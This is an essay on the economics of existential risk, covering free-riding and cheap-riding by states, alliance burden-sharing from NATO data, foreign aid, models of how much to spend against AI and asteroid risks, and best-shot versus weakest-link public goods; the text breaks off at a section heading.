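# Free-riding and the unequal capture of benefits in collective action on existential risk

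## Survival as a good that everyone shares

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Work that lowers such a risk protects everyone, including the people, companies and states that paid nothing towards it. Economists expect people to supply too little of any good that also benefits those who don't pay, since each person can hope to enjoy what others buy. This is called the free-rider problem. For human survival, it raises the questions of who will pay for the work and who will hold the gains if it succeeds.

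The United States pays for most of the search for dangerous asteroids, but every country benefits. According to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, NASA-funded surveys have found more than 98% of the roughly 30,000 asteroids and comets then known to pass near the Earth's orbit. An audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), puts the programme's 2025 budget at $41 million and the baseline cost of NEO Surveyor, a space telescope NASA was building for the search, at $1.6 billion. Congress justified the work as serving the welfare and security of the United States, while the auditors describe its aim as protecting "all nations". The search does help protect other countries, because a NASA-funded clearinghouse publishes what the telescopes find, and a warning is as useful to them as to the United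 States.

Asteroids are a small part of existential risk. Most of the undiscovered objects would devastate a region if they hit, but would not wipe out humanity. Yeomans told a congressional committee years ago that astronomers had already passed their goal of finding 90% of those a kilometre or more across, the class that includes any capable of ending civilisation. The case is useful because its structure is simple. One party pays, and nobody can stop the rest from benefiting.

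### What makes survival a public good

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out early, or it may survive but stagnate permanently, far below the technological level it could have reached. It may also reach that level in a dismal and irreparable form ("flawed realization"), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) lists three classes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Extinction comes first on both lists, and the economics of public goods fits it better than the other entries.

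A public good has two properties, which Jonathan Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, calls nonexcludability and nonrivalry. Nobody can keep others from enjoying the good, and one person's enjoyment leaves as much of it for everyone else. Nonexcludability causes most of the difficulty, because a supplier who cannot exclude people who refuse to pay has trouble charging anyone. Cooperation is also harder at a large scale. Neighbours who want a playground can usually find one another and sign a contract. With a good such as the ozone layer, the parties often cannot find one another, and a negotiator cannot easily tell a free rider from someone who does not want the good.

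Survival is close to a pure public good. A space agency that deflected an asteroid threatening all of humanity could not limit the protection to the countries that paid for it, and protecting a billion more people would not raise the risk for anyone else. But many safeguards also give their owners extra benefits. For example, a country with good telescopes can be the first to learn about a small object that threatens its own coast.

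People share the survival of humanity equally in the sense that they are all still there, but they may divide the gains that follow very unequally, because land, income, patents and political power are rival goods whose holders can shut others out. A coalition's capture is the part of those gains it ends up holding, compared with the part of the cost it bore.

A coalition here means any group that decides together how to use its resources, such as a state, an alliance, a company, a set of donors, or people who share a moral view. A small coalition has a small share of the total benefit, or of control over the future, however many members it has. A company of forty people that stands to own a large part of some future industry is therefore large, while a movement of ten million people who will own and decide almost nothing is small.

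### Paying nothing and paying too little

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together produce the problem: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little influence on what the others do. A government in this position can reason that if the others build the safeguard, it will have the safeguard without paying, and if they don't, its own money won't be enough, so either way it does better to keep the money. If every government reasons like this, all of them may end up worse off than if all had contributed.

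One possible outcome is that nobody produces the good. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is a free-rider problem without any free-riding, because there is no good to free-ride on. Another is that some members produce the good, but less of it than would be worth having, and the rest benefit without contributing.

Planetary defence has examples of both. Asteroid detection exists, and most countries benefit from it without paying. Deflection is nearer to non-production. NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can shift an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no means of deflection ready for use. Free-riding may not be the reason, since countries may lose little by waiting when no large asteroid is known to be on its way. Free-riding by other countries also doesn't fully explain why detection has been slow. In 2005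 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but set aside no money for the work. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) recounts that the survey was a low priority for years. NASA officials in 2025 and early 2026 put the share found at 40 to 45%.

Anomaly distinguishes two reasons people don't pay for a shared good. Some hope to enjoy it without paying. Others would gladly pay, but they see that free riders exist and doubt that enough people will contribute to make their own payment worthwhile.

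Between paying nothing and paying in full lies cheap-riding: a coalition pays something, but less than its share of the benefit. Suppose a project costs C and a coalition receives a fraction s of the total benefit. Its proportional payment is s × C. If it pays zero while others produce the good, it is free-riding; if it pays more than zero and less than s × C, it is cheap-riding. For a telescope that costs $1.6 billion, a coalition with 5% of the benefit would owe $80 million on this measure, and a gift of $10 million would make it a cheap rider. ("Owe" is bookkeeping here. Whether anyone has a duty to pay is a moral question, and a separate one.)

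Most real contributors to planetary defence are somewhere in this middle ground. The Minor Planet Center, the clearinghouse mentioned above, receives more than 50 million observations a year from over 2,600 observatories in 80 countries, according to the testimony of its director, Payne. Europe, Japan and China have missions under way or in preparation, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. All of them contribute something, but whether any of them is a cheap rider depends on its share of the benefit, which can be measured in lives or in wealth. A rich country with few people may pay more than its share if the measure is lives, but much less if it is wealth.

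### Free-riding and racing

Some of the danger comes from what parties do, and not from what they fail to pay for. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and Labor politician, gave a lecture on the economics of human extinction in May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), which has a simple way of showing the difference. Let p be the probability of extinction, A the stock of dangerous capability in the world (engineered pathogens, say, or powerful AI systems), and D the stock of defences. Then p rises with A and falls with D. Effort spent on mitigation, M, can work through either channel:

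dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Both products are negative. In the first, effort restrains the growth of capability; in the second, it builds up defence.

A free rider leaves D lower than it should be, while a party in a race pushes A up because a more capable weapon or product brings it profit or a strategic lead. One can tell them apart by asking how the risk to everyone else would change if the party were gone. It would stay the same without a free rider but fall without a racer. Outside money can therefore replace what a free rider withholds, whereas a race continues until the racers slow down or someone makes them.

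The distinction is less clear than that suggests, because the encyclopedia entry recognises two ways of contributing to a public good: giving up resources, as a volunteer soldier does, and restraining oneself, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. If restraint is a contribution, then a company that races ahead while its rivals hold back is free-riding on their caution. That description is accurate but leaves out the prize for being first. A country that leaves asteroid detection to NASA, by contrast, saves a little money but gains no lead over anyone. The prize can also make large coalitions the most dangerous, whereas in the ordinary free-rider problem, small ones are expected to do the least.

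Leigh thinks free-riding and the unequal capture of benefits make each other worse. The maker of a more capable technology keeps much of the profit, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to its maker's rivals and to people not yet born. Private money therefore flows faster to more capable technology than to safeguards, even when nobody intends harm.

### The gap across borders and the gap across generations

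Leigh puts the core of the problem in one inequality:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

One more unit of mitigation effort is worth more to everybody combined (its marginal social benefit) than to the party that pays for it (its marginal private benefit). A party that considers only its own benefit stops paying when the next unit would cost more than it gets back, which leaves a great deal of worthwhile effort undone.

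A hypothetical example shows how much more a project can be worth to the world than to one country. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Economists would then put the "value of a statistical life" at $1 million. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would be worth $100 to each person and $800 billion in total. A country with 1% of the world's people would receive $8 billion of that benefit. If the project costs $20 billion, the benefit to the world is forty times the cost, but a country that paid for it alone would spend $12 billion more than its own share of the benefit.

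Bostrom observed that even a large nation can capture only a small portion of the value of the safety it produces. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre where he worked, concluded that individual nations will therefore tend to underinvest in safety.

A world government would close that gap, but Bostrom argues that even a world state would capture only the benefits that go to its living citizens. The $800 billion in the example likewise counts only people alive today. Future people might gladly pay enormous sums for a little more caution now, Bostrom notes, but they have no way to do so. Leigh adds that they also cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. He also reports Ord's view that existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of making policy across generations.

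Calling the generational gap a free-rider problem is a stretch, because the unborn are not avoiding a contribution they owe. According to the encyclopedia entry, nations that persist through time face a free-rider problem over climate change, since all of them end up worse off, but the people of one generation who pass the burden on to the next do not lose by it, which makes the situation "worse than that". Extinction is a little more hopeful in this respect, because people alive now would die in it too, so they have their own reason to prevent it, though a weaker one than the full stakes would give them.

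Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how much the world should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some of Jones's calculations, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing, and his baseline for purely selfish people is above 8%. These results depend on guesses about the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it. But if they are even roughly right, people alive today are spending too little to protect themselves, even by a purely selfish standard, and future generations' lack of a say cannot fully explain the shortfall.

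The size of the generational gap is disputed. It exists only for those who give any weight to future lives. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Discounting future lives can shrink the gap almost as much. At 5% a year, as Leigh notes, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now, a conclusion few people would accept.

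David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the full value of future lives but still finds the usual estimates of the benefit of reducing that risk much too high. Bostrom estimated that the Earth could hold at least 10^16 future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that those future lives depend on humanity also surviving every later century, and that people today can do little about risks in the distant future. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need the risk in each century to fall to between one and two in a million. Humanity can expect to complete only about four more centuries if the risk stays at 20% a century, and about ninety-nine if it stays at 1%.

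In that case, the gap is real but far from astronomical, unless risk is about to fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad concludes that existential risk is a hard problem of coordination between generations. The value of one generation's effort to later generations depends on whether they also make an effort.

Two of the five forces that Leigh blames for underinvestment concern borders and generations, and a third is the tilt of innovation towards capability. The other two are uncertainty about the size of the risks and the politics of prevention, in which voters and ministers see little reward for disasters that never happen. These last two would hold back even a single coalition that owned the whole benefit, so low spending on survival is weak evidence of free-riding on its own. It would be better evidence if coalitions with smaller shares of the benefit also paid proportionally less.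 Leigh's inequality gives the direction of the error, but its size still has to be measured.

### Hard cases

Some measures against extinction are not public goods. A bunker that saves only its owners is one example, because they can keep others out and each place taken leaves one fewer for anyone else. The free-rider argument therefore gives no reason to expect too few bunkers, and an owner who feels safe in one may care less about preventing the catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from 99% to 100% is a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it also eliminates humanity's whole future. A bunker can help prevent only that last step. It does not protect the people outside, so they cannot free-ride on its protection. If they want humanity to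 continue regardless of their own fate, the bunker provides them with a moral public good, one that people want to exist for moral reasons whether or not they benefit from it themselves. When a state taxes everyone to build shelters for a chosen few, most of those who pay get no place, which is the reverse of the usual complaint that free-riders benefit without paying.

Preventing extinction can fairly be said to benefit everyone, but this is doubtful for some catastrophes that leave people alive. *The Precipice* counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom imagines a global regime that makes its own overthrow impossible through total surveillance and chemical control of its subjects' minds. Such a regime might suit its rulers, so preventing it is a public good for the people it would rule but a loss to those who expect to rule. If the would-be rulers refuse to help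 prevent it, they are opponents rather than free riders, and no scheme for sharing the burden will persuade them to help. The encyclopedia entry's definition of a collective action problem requires that everyone do better if all cooperate, and that condition fails here. Bostrom also notes that a world authority strong enough to police every dangerous technology would itself create a risk of this kind.

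Some people do not value survival, or say they do not. Anomaly points out that a "good" in economics is anything that satisfies a desire, so one person's public good can be another's nuisance. A park is a burden to someone with a pollen allergy, and taxing that person to pay for it looks more like redistribution than mutual benefit. Bostrom does not define extinction as bad, and he cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends as long as the end does not come too soon.

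But few people who agree with Lenman want to die next year. Even if they place no value on the distant future, they benefit from surviving the present decade, so their share of the benefit is small rather than zero. A person who gained nothing would not be free-riding by refusing to contribute, because free-riding means enjoying the good. But indifference is easy to claim, and a free rider has a strong reason to claim it. Asking people what they would pay does not settle whether they are indifferent. In one survey that Anomaly cites, some people offered more for each of three wilderness areas, when asked about them one at a time, than for all three together.

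## Why a small coalition pays less than its share

A coalition can value survival highly and still have good reason to pay nothing for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group is large and each member receives only a tiny part of the benefit, usually no member will buy any of the shared good. This is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) extended the argument to small groups of countries, where some members have enough at stake to pay a great deal. They predicted that the members with the most to gain would pay more than their share, the rest would pay less, and the alliance as a whole would buy too little.

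### Where each coalition stops paying

Suppose that several countries can buy safety at the same price, and that a dollar buys the same amount whoever spends it. (That fails for some risks, for example where effort is useless below a threshold or where the least careful party sets the danger for everyone.) Each country takes the others' payments as given and counts only its own benefit. As in Leigh's account, it stops paying where

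its own marginal benefit = marginal cost.

The best stopping point for the group lies further on, where

the sum of all members' marginal benefits = marginal cost.

Because all the countries share the same total amount of safety, the country with the most to lose may still want more when the others are satisfied with that total. It then keeps paying alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Before they form an alliance, each buys some defence, and Big Atlantis buys more. If both kept buying the same amounts as allies, each would have more defence than it wanted at that price, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when their combined defence falls to the amount it would have bought alone. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

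In this invented example, the risk of extinction is 10% × e^(−G/10), where G is the total that all countries spend, in billions of dollars. One large country values its survival at $2,000bn, and ten small countries value theirs at $200bn each. For a country that values survival at V billion dollars, the next billion spent is worth V × 0.01 × e^(−G/10) billion, and the country stops spending when this falls to 1. The large country stops when 20 × e^(−G/10) = 1, which gives G = 10 × ln 20, or about $30bn. A small country on its own would stop when 2 × e^(−G/10) = 1, at about $7bn.

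| Who pays | Total spent | Risk left | Net gain of the large country | Net gain of each small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| One small country | $6.9bn | 5% | $100bn | $3.1bn for the one that pays, $10bn for the others |
| The large country | $30bn | 0.5% | $160bn | $19bn |
| Everyone, in proportion to benefit | $36.9bn | 0.25% | $176.6bn | $17.7bn |

The large country paying alone is the only outcome in which no country has a reason to change what it does. Once $30bn is in place, another dollar is worth ten cents to a small country. The ten small countries together receive $190bn, half of the $380bn gross benefit, and pay nothing. Each receives 5% of the benefit, so by the proportional measure it owes $1.5bn of the $30bn.

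The world loses little by this. The best total would be about $37bn, so spending falls $7bn short, which reduces the world's combined net gains by about $3bn out of a possible $353bn. Small coalitions that hold back do the most damage when there is no large one to pay in their place. If the large country broke up into ten small ones, none would want total spending above $7bn, the risk would stay at 5%, and the loss would be about $160bn.

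In the illustration, a threat by the large country to stop paying unless the others contribute would be weak. If it stopped and one small country stepped in, the large country's net gain would fall from $160bn to $100bn. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly argue that the larger ally in an alliance has more to lose from withholding its contribution and less to gain from hard bargaining, since even a generous small ally can add only a little. The small countries would turn down a proportional agreement if they expected the large one to pay anyway, because each would net $17.7bn under the agreement and $19bn without it.

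Large and small members can contribute unequally without differing in character. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that large and small countries alike were following their national interest, at a time when many Americans attributed the gap in contributions to superior American morals. They expected appeals to fairness to be divisive and to change little.

### One coalition's gift displaces another's

In the illustration, a gift from a small country would not lower the risk. If the small country gave $5bn, the large country would need to spend only $25bn to bring the total to $30bn, so the gift would save the large country $5bn and leave the risk at 0.5%.

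Displacement is complete in that illustration because it ignores changes in wealth. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied the more general case. Suppose a giver has income w and the others give a total of H. The giver can then choose any total from H upwards, so w + H works like an income to divide between private spending and the public good. When the others give a dollar more, w + H rises by a dollar. The giver will usually want a little more of both, and so will cut the gift by less than a dollar.

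It follows, surprisingly, that moving money from one giver to another can leave total giving unchanged. If one giver loses a dollar and gives a dollar less, while another gains that dollar and gives a dollar more, w + H doesn't change for anyone, so nobody has a reason to adjust further. This holds only for small transfers among people who give both before and after. Larger transfers change who gives, and therefore the total.

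The same model has a less plausible implication. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that among people with identical tastes, those below an income threshold give nothing and those above it give away everything beyond it, so all givers end up with the same private consumption. No real group of donors looks like this, which suggests that people also give for reasons the model leaves out, such as satisfaction in the act of giving. In other versions of the model, very few people do all the giving. Faias and colleagues cite a result by the economist James Andreoni that when there are many potential givers, only the richest gives. The others can even benefit from handing that person more money. For example, if two non-givers each hand a dollar to the one giver, all three gain as long as the extra giving is worth more than a dollar to each non-giver.

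It is uncertain how much one gift displaces another in practice. Barbieri and Malueg show that when givers have private information, each dollar given can displace less than a dollar, exactly a dollar or more than a dollar of other giving. Danger can also prevent displacement. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Britain as an exception to their rule because it kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. In an all-out war, a country may spend all the income freed up by an ally's help on defence. If it does, the smaller allies do not tend to pay less than their share, although total defence spending is still too low.

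For existential risk, this means that a small donor's money matters most when it funds work that no larger party would have paid for, because it then doesn't replace anyone else's spending. Money for a telescope that a government would have built anyway mostly saves the government money.

### Why small coalitions pay a little

In practice, small countries rarely contribute nothing. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, also use the term "cheap-riding" for contributing too little, but they compare the contribution with what efficiency requires, not with the coalition's share of the benefit. They expect cheap-riding when a party receives a substantial part of the benefit, or when contributing itself brings it a separate benefit.

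In their numerical example, one country is four times the size of the other, and the marginal cost of effort rises with each unit a country supplies. The larger country contributes 1.372 units and the smaller one 0.086, about 16 times less. The gap in contributions is wider than the gap in size because the larger country gains four times as much from each unit and can also supply four times as much before its marginal cost reaches the same level. The smaller country receives a fifth of the combined benefit but supplies only about 6% of the total effort.

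The small country pays something because its first units of effort cost almost nothing. A government that already has an observatory, for example, can report asteroid sightings for very little. In the illustration with eleven countries, every unit of safety cost the same, so the small countries paid nothing. Whether a small coalition contributes a little or nothing may therefore depend more on how its costs rise with effort than on how much it cares about the risk.

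Chen and Zeckhauser also find that the smaller country would do worse if both paid according to their benefits. Its payoff would drop from 0.347 to 0.070, while the larger country's would rise from −0.375 to 0.279. The payoffs have no natural unit, so only the differences matter. The smaller country thus has a credible reason to refuse that arrangement, and its small size gives it bargaining power.

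### What a large country gains for itself

If the largest party pays for almost everything, the amount it would pay for purely selfish reasons matters. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats the risk of extinction like any other risk of death. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when setting safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

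In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and spending to reduce a single risk, which strikes, if at all, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending is at its best level when

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption at $56,000, v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, both deliberately low values, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

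The full model gives much higher figures. Jones starts from a 1% risk, assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and supposes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, without any weight on future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. He also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, the figure Leigh's lecture quoted. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

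Jones's weakest assumption is about how effectively spending reduces the risk. Nobody has measured how much of the risk from AI would be removed by spending a year's GDP, and Jones lets the fraction range from zero to almost all of the removable part. But even a tenth of his average estimate of how much to spend would be 0.8% of GDP, a very large sum for a country such as the United States.

"Selfish" in this model describes a whole society that decides as one. Everyone in it pays at the same time, and each person's payment buys safety for the rest. A smaller society gets less safety from the same share of its income. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best if

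ξ × T × W < 1.

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to escape the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones's baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cut-off. Jones does not apply the formula to smaller countries, but he uses American values for life and consumption, so the baseline can stand for the United States. A country a fifth of that size, with equally rich citizens, would buy a fifth as much safety with the same share of income. The product would then be 0.6, which is below the cut-off, so the country should spend nothing, even if nobody else was spending anything.

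A separate calculation by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley leads to the same contrast. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue, as Jones notes, that standard American cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against catastrophes without counting future generations. Their package of measures would cost the US government about $400bn over a decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by one in a thousand. On those figures, the package passes the test that agencies apply to other safety measures, though not by a wide margin.

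The same package falls far short of passing a cost-benefit test for the United Kingdom. The country has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The benefit is therefore about a twenty-fifth as large, for the same cost. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start, that the risk falls only at the end of the decade, and that preventing smaller catastrophes adds no benefit. More generous assumptions would raise the estimated benefit, but they would have to raise it many times over for the package to pass.

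Britain could buy a small part of the package, but if every part yields the same safety per pound, that part fails the cost-benefit test by the same factor as the whole. A British contribution passes only if it funds measures that yield far more safety per pound than average and that nobody else has already paid for. If the United States acts in its own interest, it will probably buy those measures first.

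### NATO in 1964 and in 2026

Military alliances provide the oldest test of the prediction. Olson and Zeckhauser compared the national income of fourteen NATO members in 1964 with the share each spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7%. The rank correlation between income and share was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. For 1960, it was 0.64.

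The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share of it on defense, 7.7%. Its soldiers strengthened the alliance, but it had raised them to fight an independence movement in its colony Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces, because each member also arms for private reasons.

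Their strongest evidence concerns the pipelines and supply depots that NATO members pay for jointly. Each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost of every addition, so a country that voted for more paid only part of the price. For these facilities, the correlation between national income and the share of income paid was −0.54, meaning that smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income. National character can't easily explain why the same countries behaved in opposite ways under two methods of payment. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment method, because the facilities stood in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and brought them foreign currency.

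The ranking for 2026 is very different. According to NATO's estimates, which Dagens' *New estimates* lists in full, Lithuania (5.33%), Estonia (5.10%), Latvia (4.92%), Poland (4.68%) and Greece (3.65%) spend the largest shares of GDP on defence. The United States and Norway each spend 3.17%, Germany 2.69%, France 2.22%, Luxembourg 2.03% and Spain 2.00%. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that only five members will reach the new 3.5% guideline this year, including the three small Baltic states.

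Geography explains much of this, since the Baltic states border Russia and Spain does not. The ten European members that CEPA counts as defence hawks are Germany, Poland and the eight Nordic and Baltic countries. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for such cases. In their model a country is "large" if it places a high value on the shared good, and they noted that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more. But this makes the theory hard to refute without an independent measure of how much each country values defence, because a defender can say that any small country that pays a lot must value it highly.

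The change over time is one such measure. According to NATO figures reported in The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты*, Lithuania's defence spending has risen by 777% since 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, while that of the United States has risen by 13.8%. A greater threat can explain Lithuania's increase, but size cannot, because its economy was small in 2014 and still is. A loss of confidence in American help could also explain part of it, since the theory predicts that an ally will pay more when it counts on less from others. Both changes happened in the same years, so the spending totals cannot show how much each contributed.

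For the alliance as a whole, the burden is now close to proportional. DW reports that the United States paid 64% of all NATO spending in 2024 and 59% in 2025. The Insider and ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, report estimates for 2026 of $850bn for the United States (3.17% of its GDP) and $634bn for Europe and Canada (2.53% of theirs). On these figures, the United States would account for about 52% of the alliance's GDP and about 57% of its spending. Some of what it pays also serves American aims outside the alliance.

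Targets also seem to affect how much members spend. In 2014, NATO members agreed to spend 2% of GDP, whatever their size. Only three did so that year, and seven in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*. By 2025, all but three of the members with armed forces had reached the target, according to the revised figures ICDS gives. In 2026, ten of them will be only slightly above 2.0%. The theory of alliances does not predict a cluster at a round number. The cluster seems to come from governments that would rather pay less but do not want others to see them miss the target.

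Even the measure is open to dispute. Hildebrandt (1990), in *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, proposed counting only the part of a country's contribution that spills over to its allies, and dividing it by the country's income plus the spillover it receives from them. A brigade on the Lithuanian border protects Lithuania much more than Portugal, so on such a measure Lithuania's 5.33% might be a smaller contribution to the alliance than it appears.

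### Foreign aid and the price of status

Foreign aid seems closer to the problem of existential risk than defence does, because the people who benefit often live far from those who pay. If the citizens of many rich countries want less poverty in the world, each country's aid serves a wish they all share. Aid is then a moral public good, and the theory predicts that large donors will give a larger share of their income.

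Olson and Zeckhauser found some support for this. In data for 1960, the correlation between national income and the share given as aid was 0.77. In different data for 1962, from twelve countries, it was 0.44, too weak to rule out chance. They withheld judgement, partly because many donors directed their aid to past or present colonies, where those donors had interests.

Later figures go against the prediction. Around 2020, the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden were at the top of the OECD's table, each giving about 0.9% of its national income. None of them is a large economy. If size determined the share of income a country gives, the United States should have been at the top.

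Wealth alone is a poor explanation, since the United States is rich too. Status is a more plausible one. Donors are usually ranked by the percentage of national income they give, so a small country can reach a high rank for less money. Giving 0.9% costs $900 million for a country with a national income of $100bn and $180bn for a country with $20,000bn. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested something similar about NATO's pipelines, where a small ally could win prestige at low cost by offering a larger percentage. Norwegians and Swedes may also simply care more about distant poverty. Aid rankings don't show which explanation is right, because a country would give generously whether it cared or wanted to seem caring.

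A shared target does not explain the pattern well either. Donor countries have long had a goal of giving 0.7% of national income, but by about 2020 they were giving a smaller share than in 1960, and agreements on the goal had no clear effect on the trend.

### Separating size from its companions

A correlation with country size may reflect some other difference between large and small countries, such as wealth. When Olson and Zeckhauser held income per head constant, the correlation between size and defence spending did not weaken. On the measure they used for this test, it was 0.45 with the adjustment and 0.38 without.

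Chen and Zeckhauser tried to separate several explanations using countries' pledges for the 2015 Paris climate conference. A stable climate is also a public good, but no alliance staff pressed small countries to contribute. They estimated how far each pledge would cut emissions below the level expected for 2030 (2025 for the United States), and divided the cut by national income. Across 106 countries, larger economies tended to pledge larger cuts per dollar of income, with a rank correlation of 0.34.

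The relation shrank to 0.11 when Chen and Zeckhauser controlled for income per head, pollution and vulnerability to climate change, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Adding a measure of how much citizens cared about the environment raised it to 0.17 but left only thirty countries in the sample. Income per head had no relation to the pledges once they controlled for the other factors. They call size a robust predictor, which seems too strong a claim for correlations this weak.

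The pledges are also uncertain evidence, partly because a pledge costs a country nothing until it acts. About a third of the pledges contained no usable number, and dozens of countries submitted nothing. Chen and Zeckhauser ranked both groups below every country that had set a target. But some small governments may have lacked the staff to calculate a target, in which case the test would partly measure administrative capacity.

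Size therefore seems to matter, but a nearby threat, a public spending target or an inexpensive way to gain prestige can outweigh it. Fewer of these incentives apply to work against extinction. The danger threatens every country, so none is closer to it than the others, although governments may still differ in how seriously they take it. No well-known table ranks countries by the share of income they spend on preventing extinction. Small coalitions can therefore be expected to hold back more on this work than they do in NATO today. The American lead in asteroid detection fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence because the United States already had a large space agency, which also gains work, equipment and prestige from the search.

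## How the kind of risk decides who has to contribute

The argument that small coalitions would hold back assumed that a dollar buys the same amount of safety whoever spends it, but this isn't true for many dangers. One spacecraft can deflect an asteroid even if most countries have none, whereas a single careless laboratory can release a pathogen even if all the others are safe.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified such cases by how separate efforts combine into the amount of a good that everyone enjoys. In the standard theory, the amount is the sum of the efforts. Hirshleifer studied two other rules, under which the amount equals the largest single effort or the smallest. Scott Barrett, an economist who works on treaties, applied the same distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Goods with a threshold are a fourth type.

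| Type | How much safety everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Best effort | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest effort | The smallest single effort | Eradicating smallpox |
| Threshold | Nothing until the sum reaches a fixed amount, then all of it | Keeping warming below a point of abrupt change |

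When the result depends on total effort, a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions can reduce them by at most 1%. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett calls climate change the hardest of these goods to supply. When he wrote, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, each caused no more than a quarter of the problem, so no country could solve it alone.

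### Where one effort is enough

Barrett also imagines that astronomers find an asteroid that will almost certainly wipe out humanity in 25 years. He is confident that someone would pay to deflect it, because a single country would gain enough to pay for it alone. If we again assume a country of 80 million people that values each life at $1 million, its survival is worth $80 trillion to it, far more than the $20 billion a mission might cost.

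His confidence depends on the impact being nearly certain. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, deflection would be worth $80 billion to that country, still four times what it costs. At one in ten thousand, the country would again be unwilling to pay alone.

A small coalition can safely free-ride on asteroid deflection. An incomplete spacecraft can't deflect an asteroid, and if the coalition paid part of the cost of a complete one, it would only save money for a larger country that would have paid anyway.

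Hirshleifer nevertheless concluded that the best-effort rule makes the undersupply of public goods worse. The trouble comes when several countries could each do the job. Suppose that n countries each value deflection at $80 billion, that the mission costs $20 billion, and that each must decide without knowing what the others will do. Every country would pay if it were sure that nobody else would, and would keep its money if it were sure that somebody else would. In the symmetrical equilibrium, each acts with a probability p that leaves the others indifferent:

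(1 − p)^(n−1) = 20/80

With two countries, each acts with probability p = 75%, and the chance that neither acts is about 6%. With five, p falls to 29%, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 18%. Real governments would see that nobody had launched, so delay is the more likely result. The problem almost vanishes when extinction is certain, since the mission then costs a tiny fraction of what it saves.

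Laboratory evidence supports Hirshleifer's ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under each of the three rules. Participants free-rode most under best effort and least under weakest effort.

### Where the least careful party sets the danger

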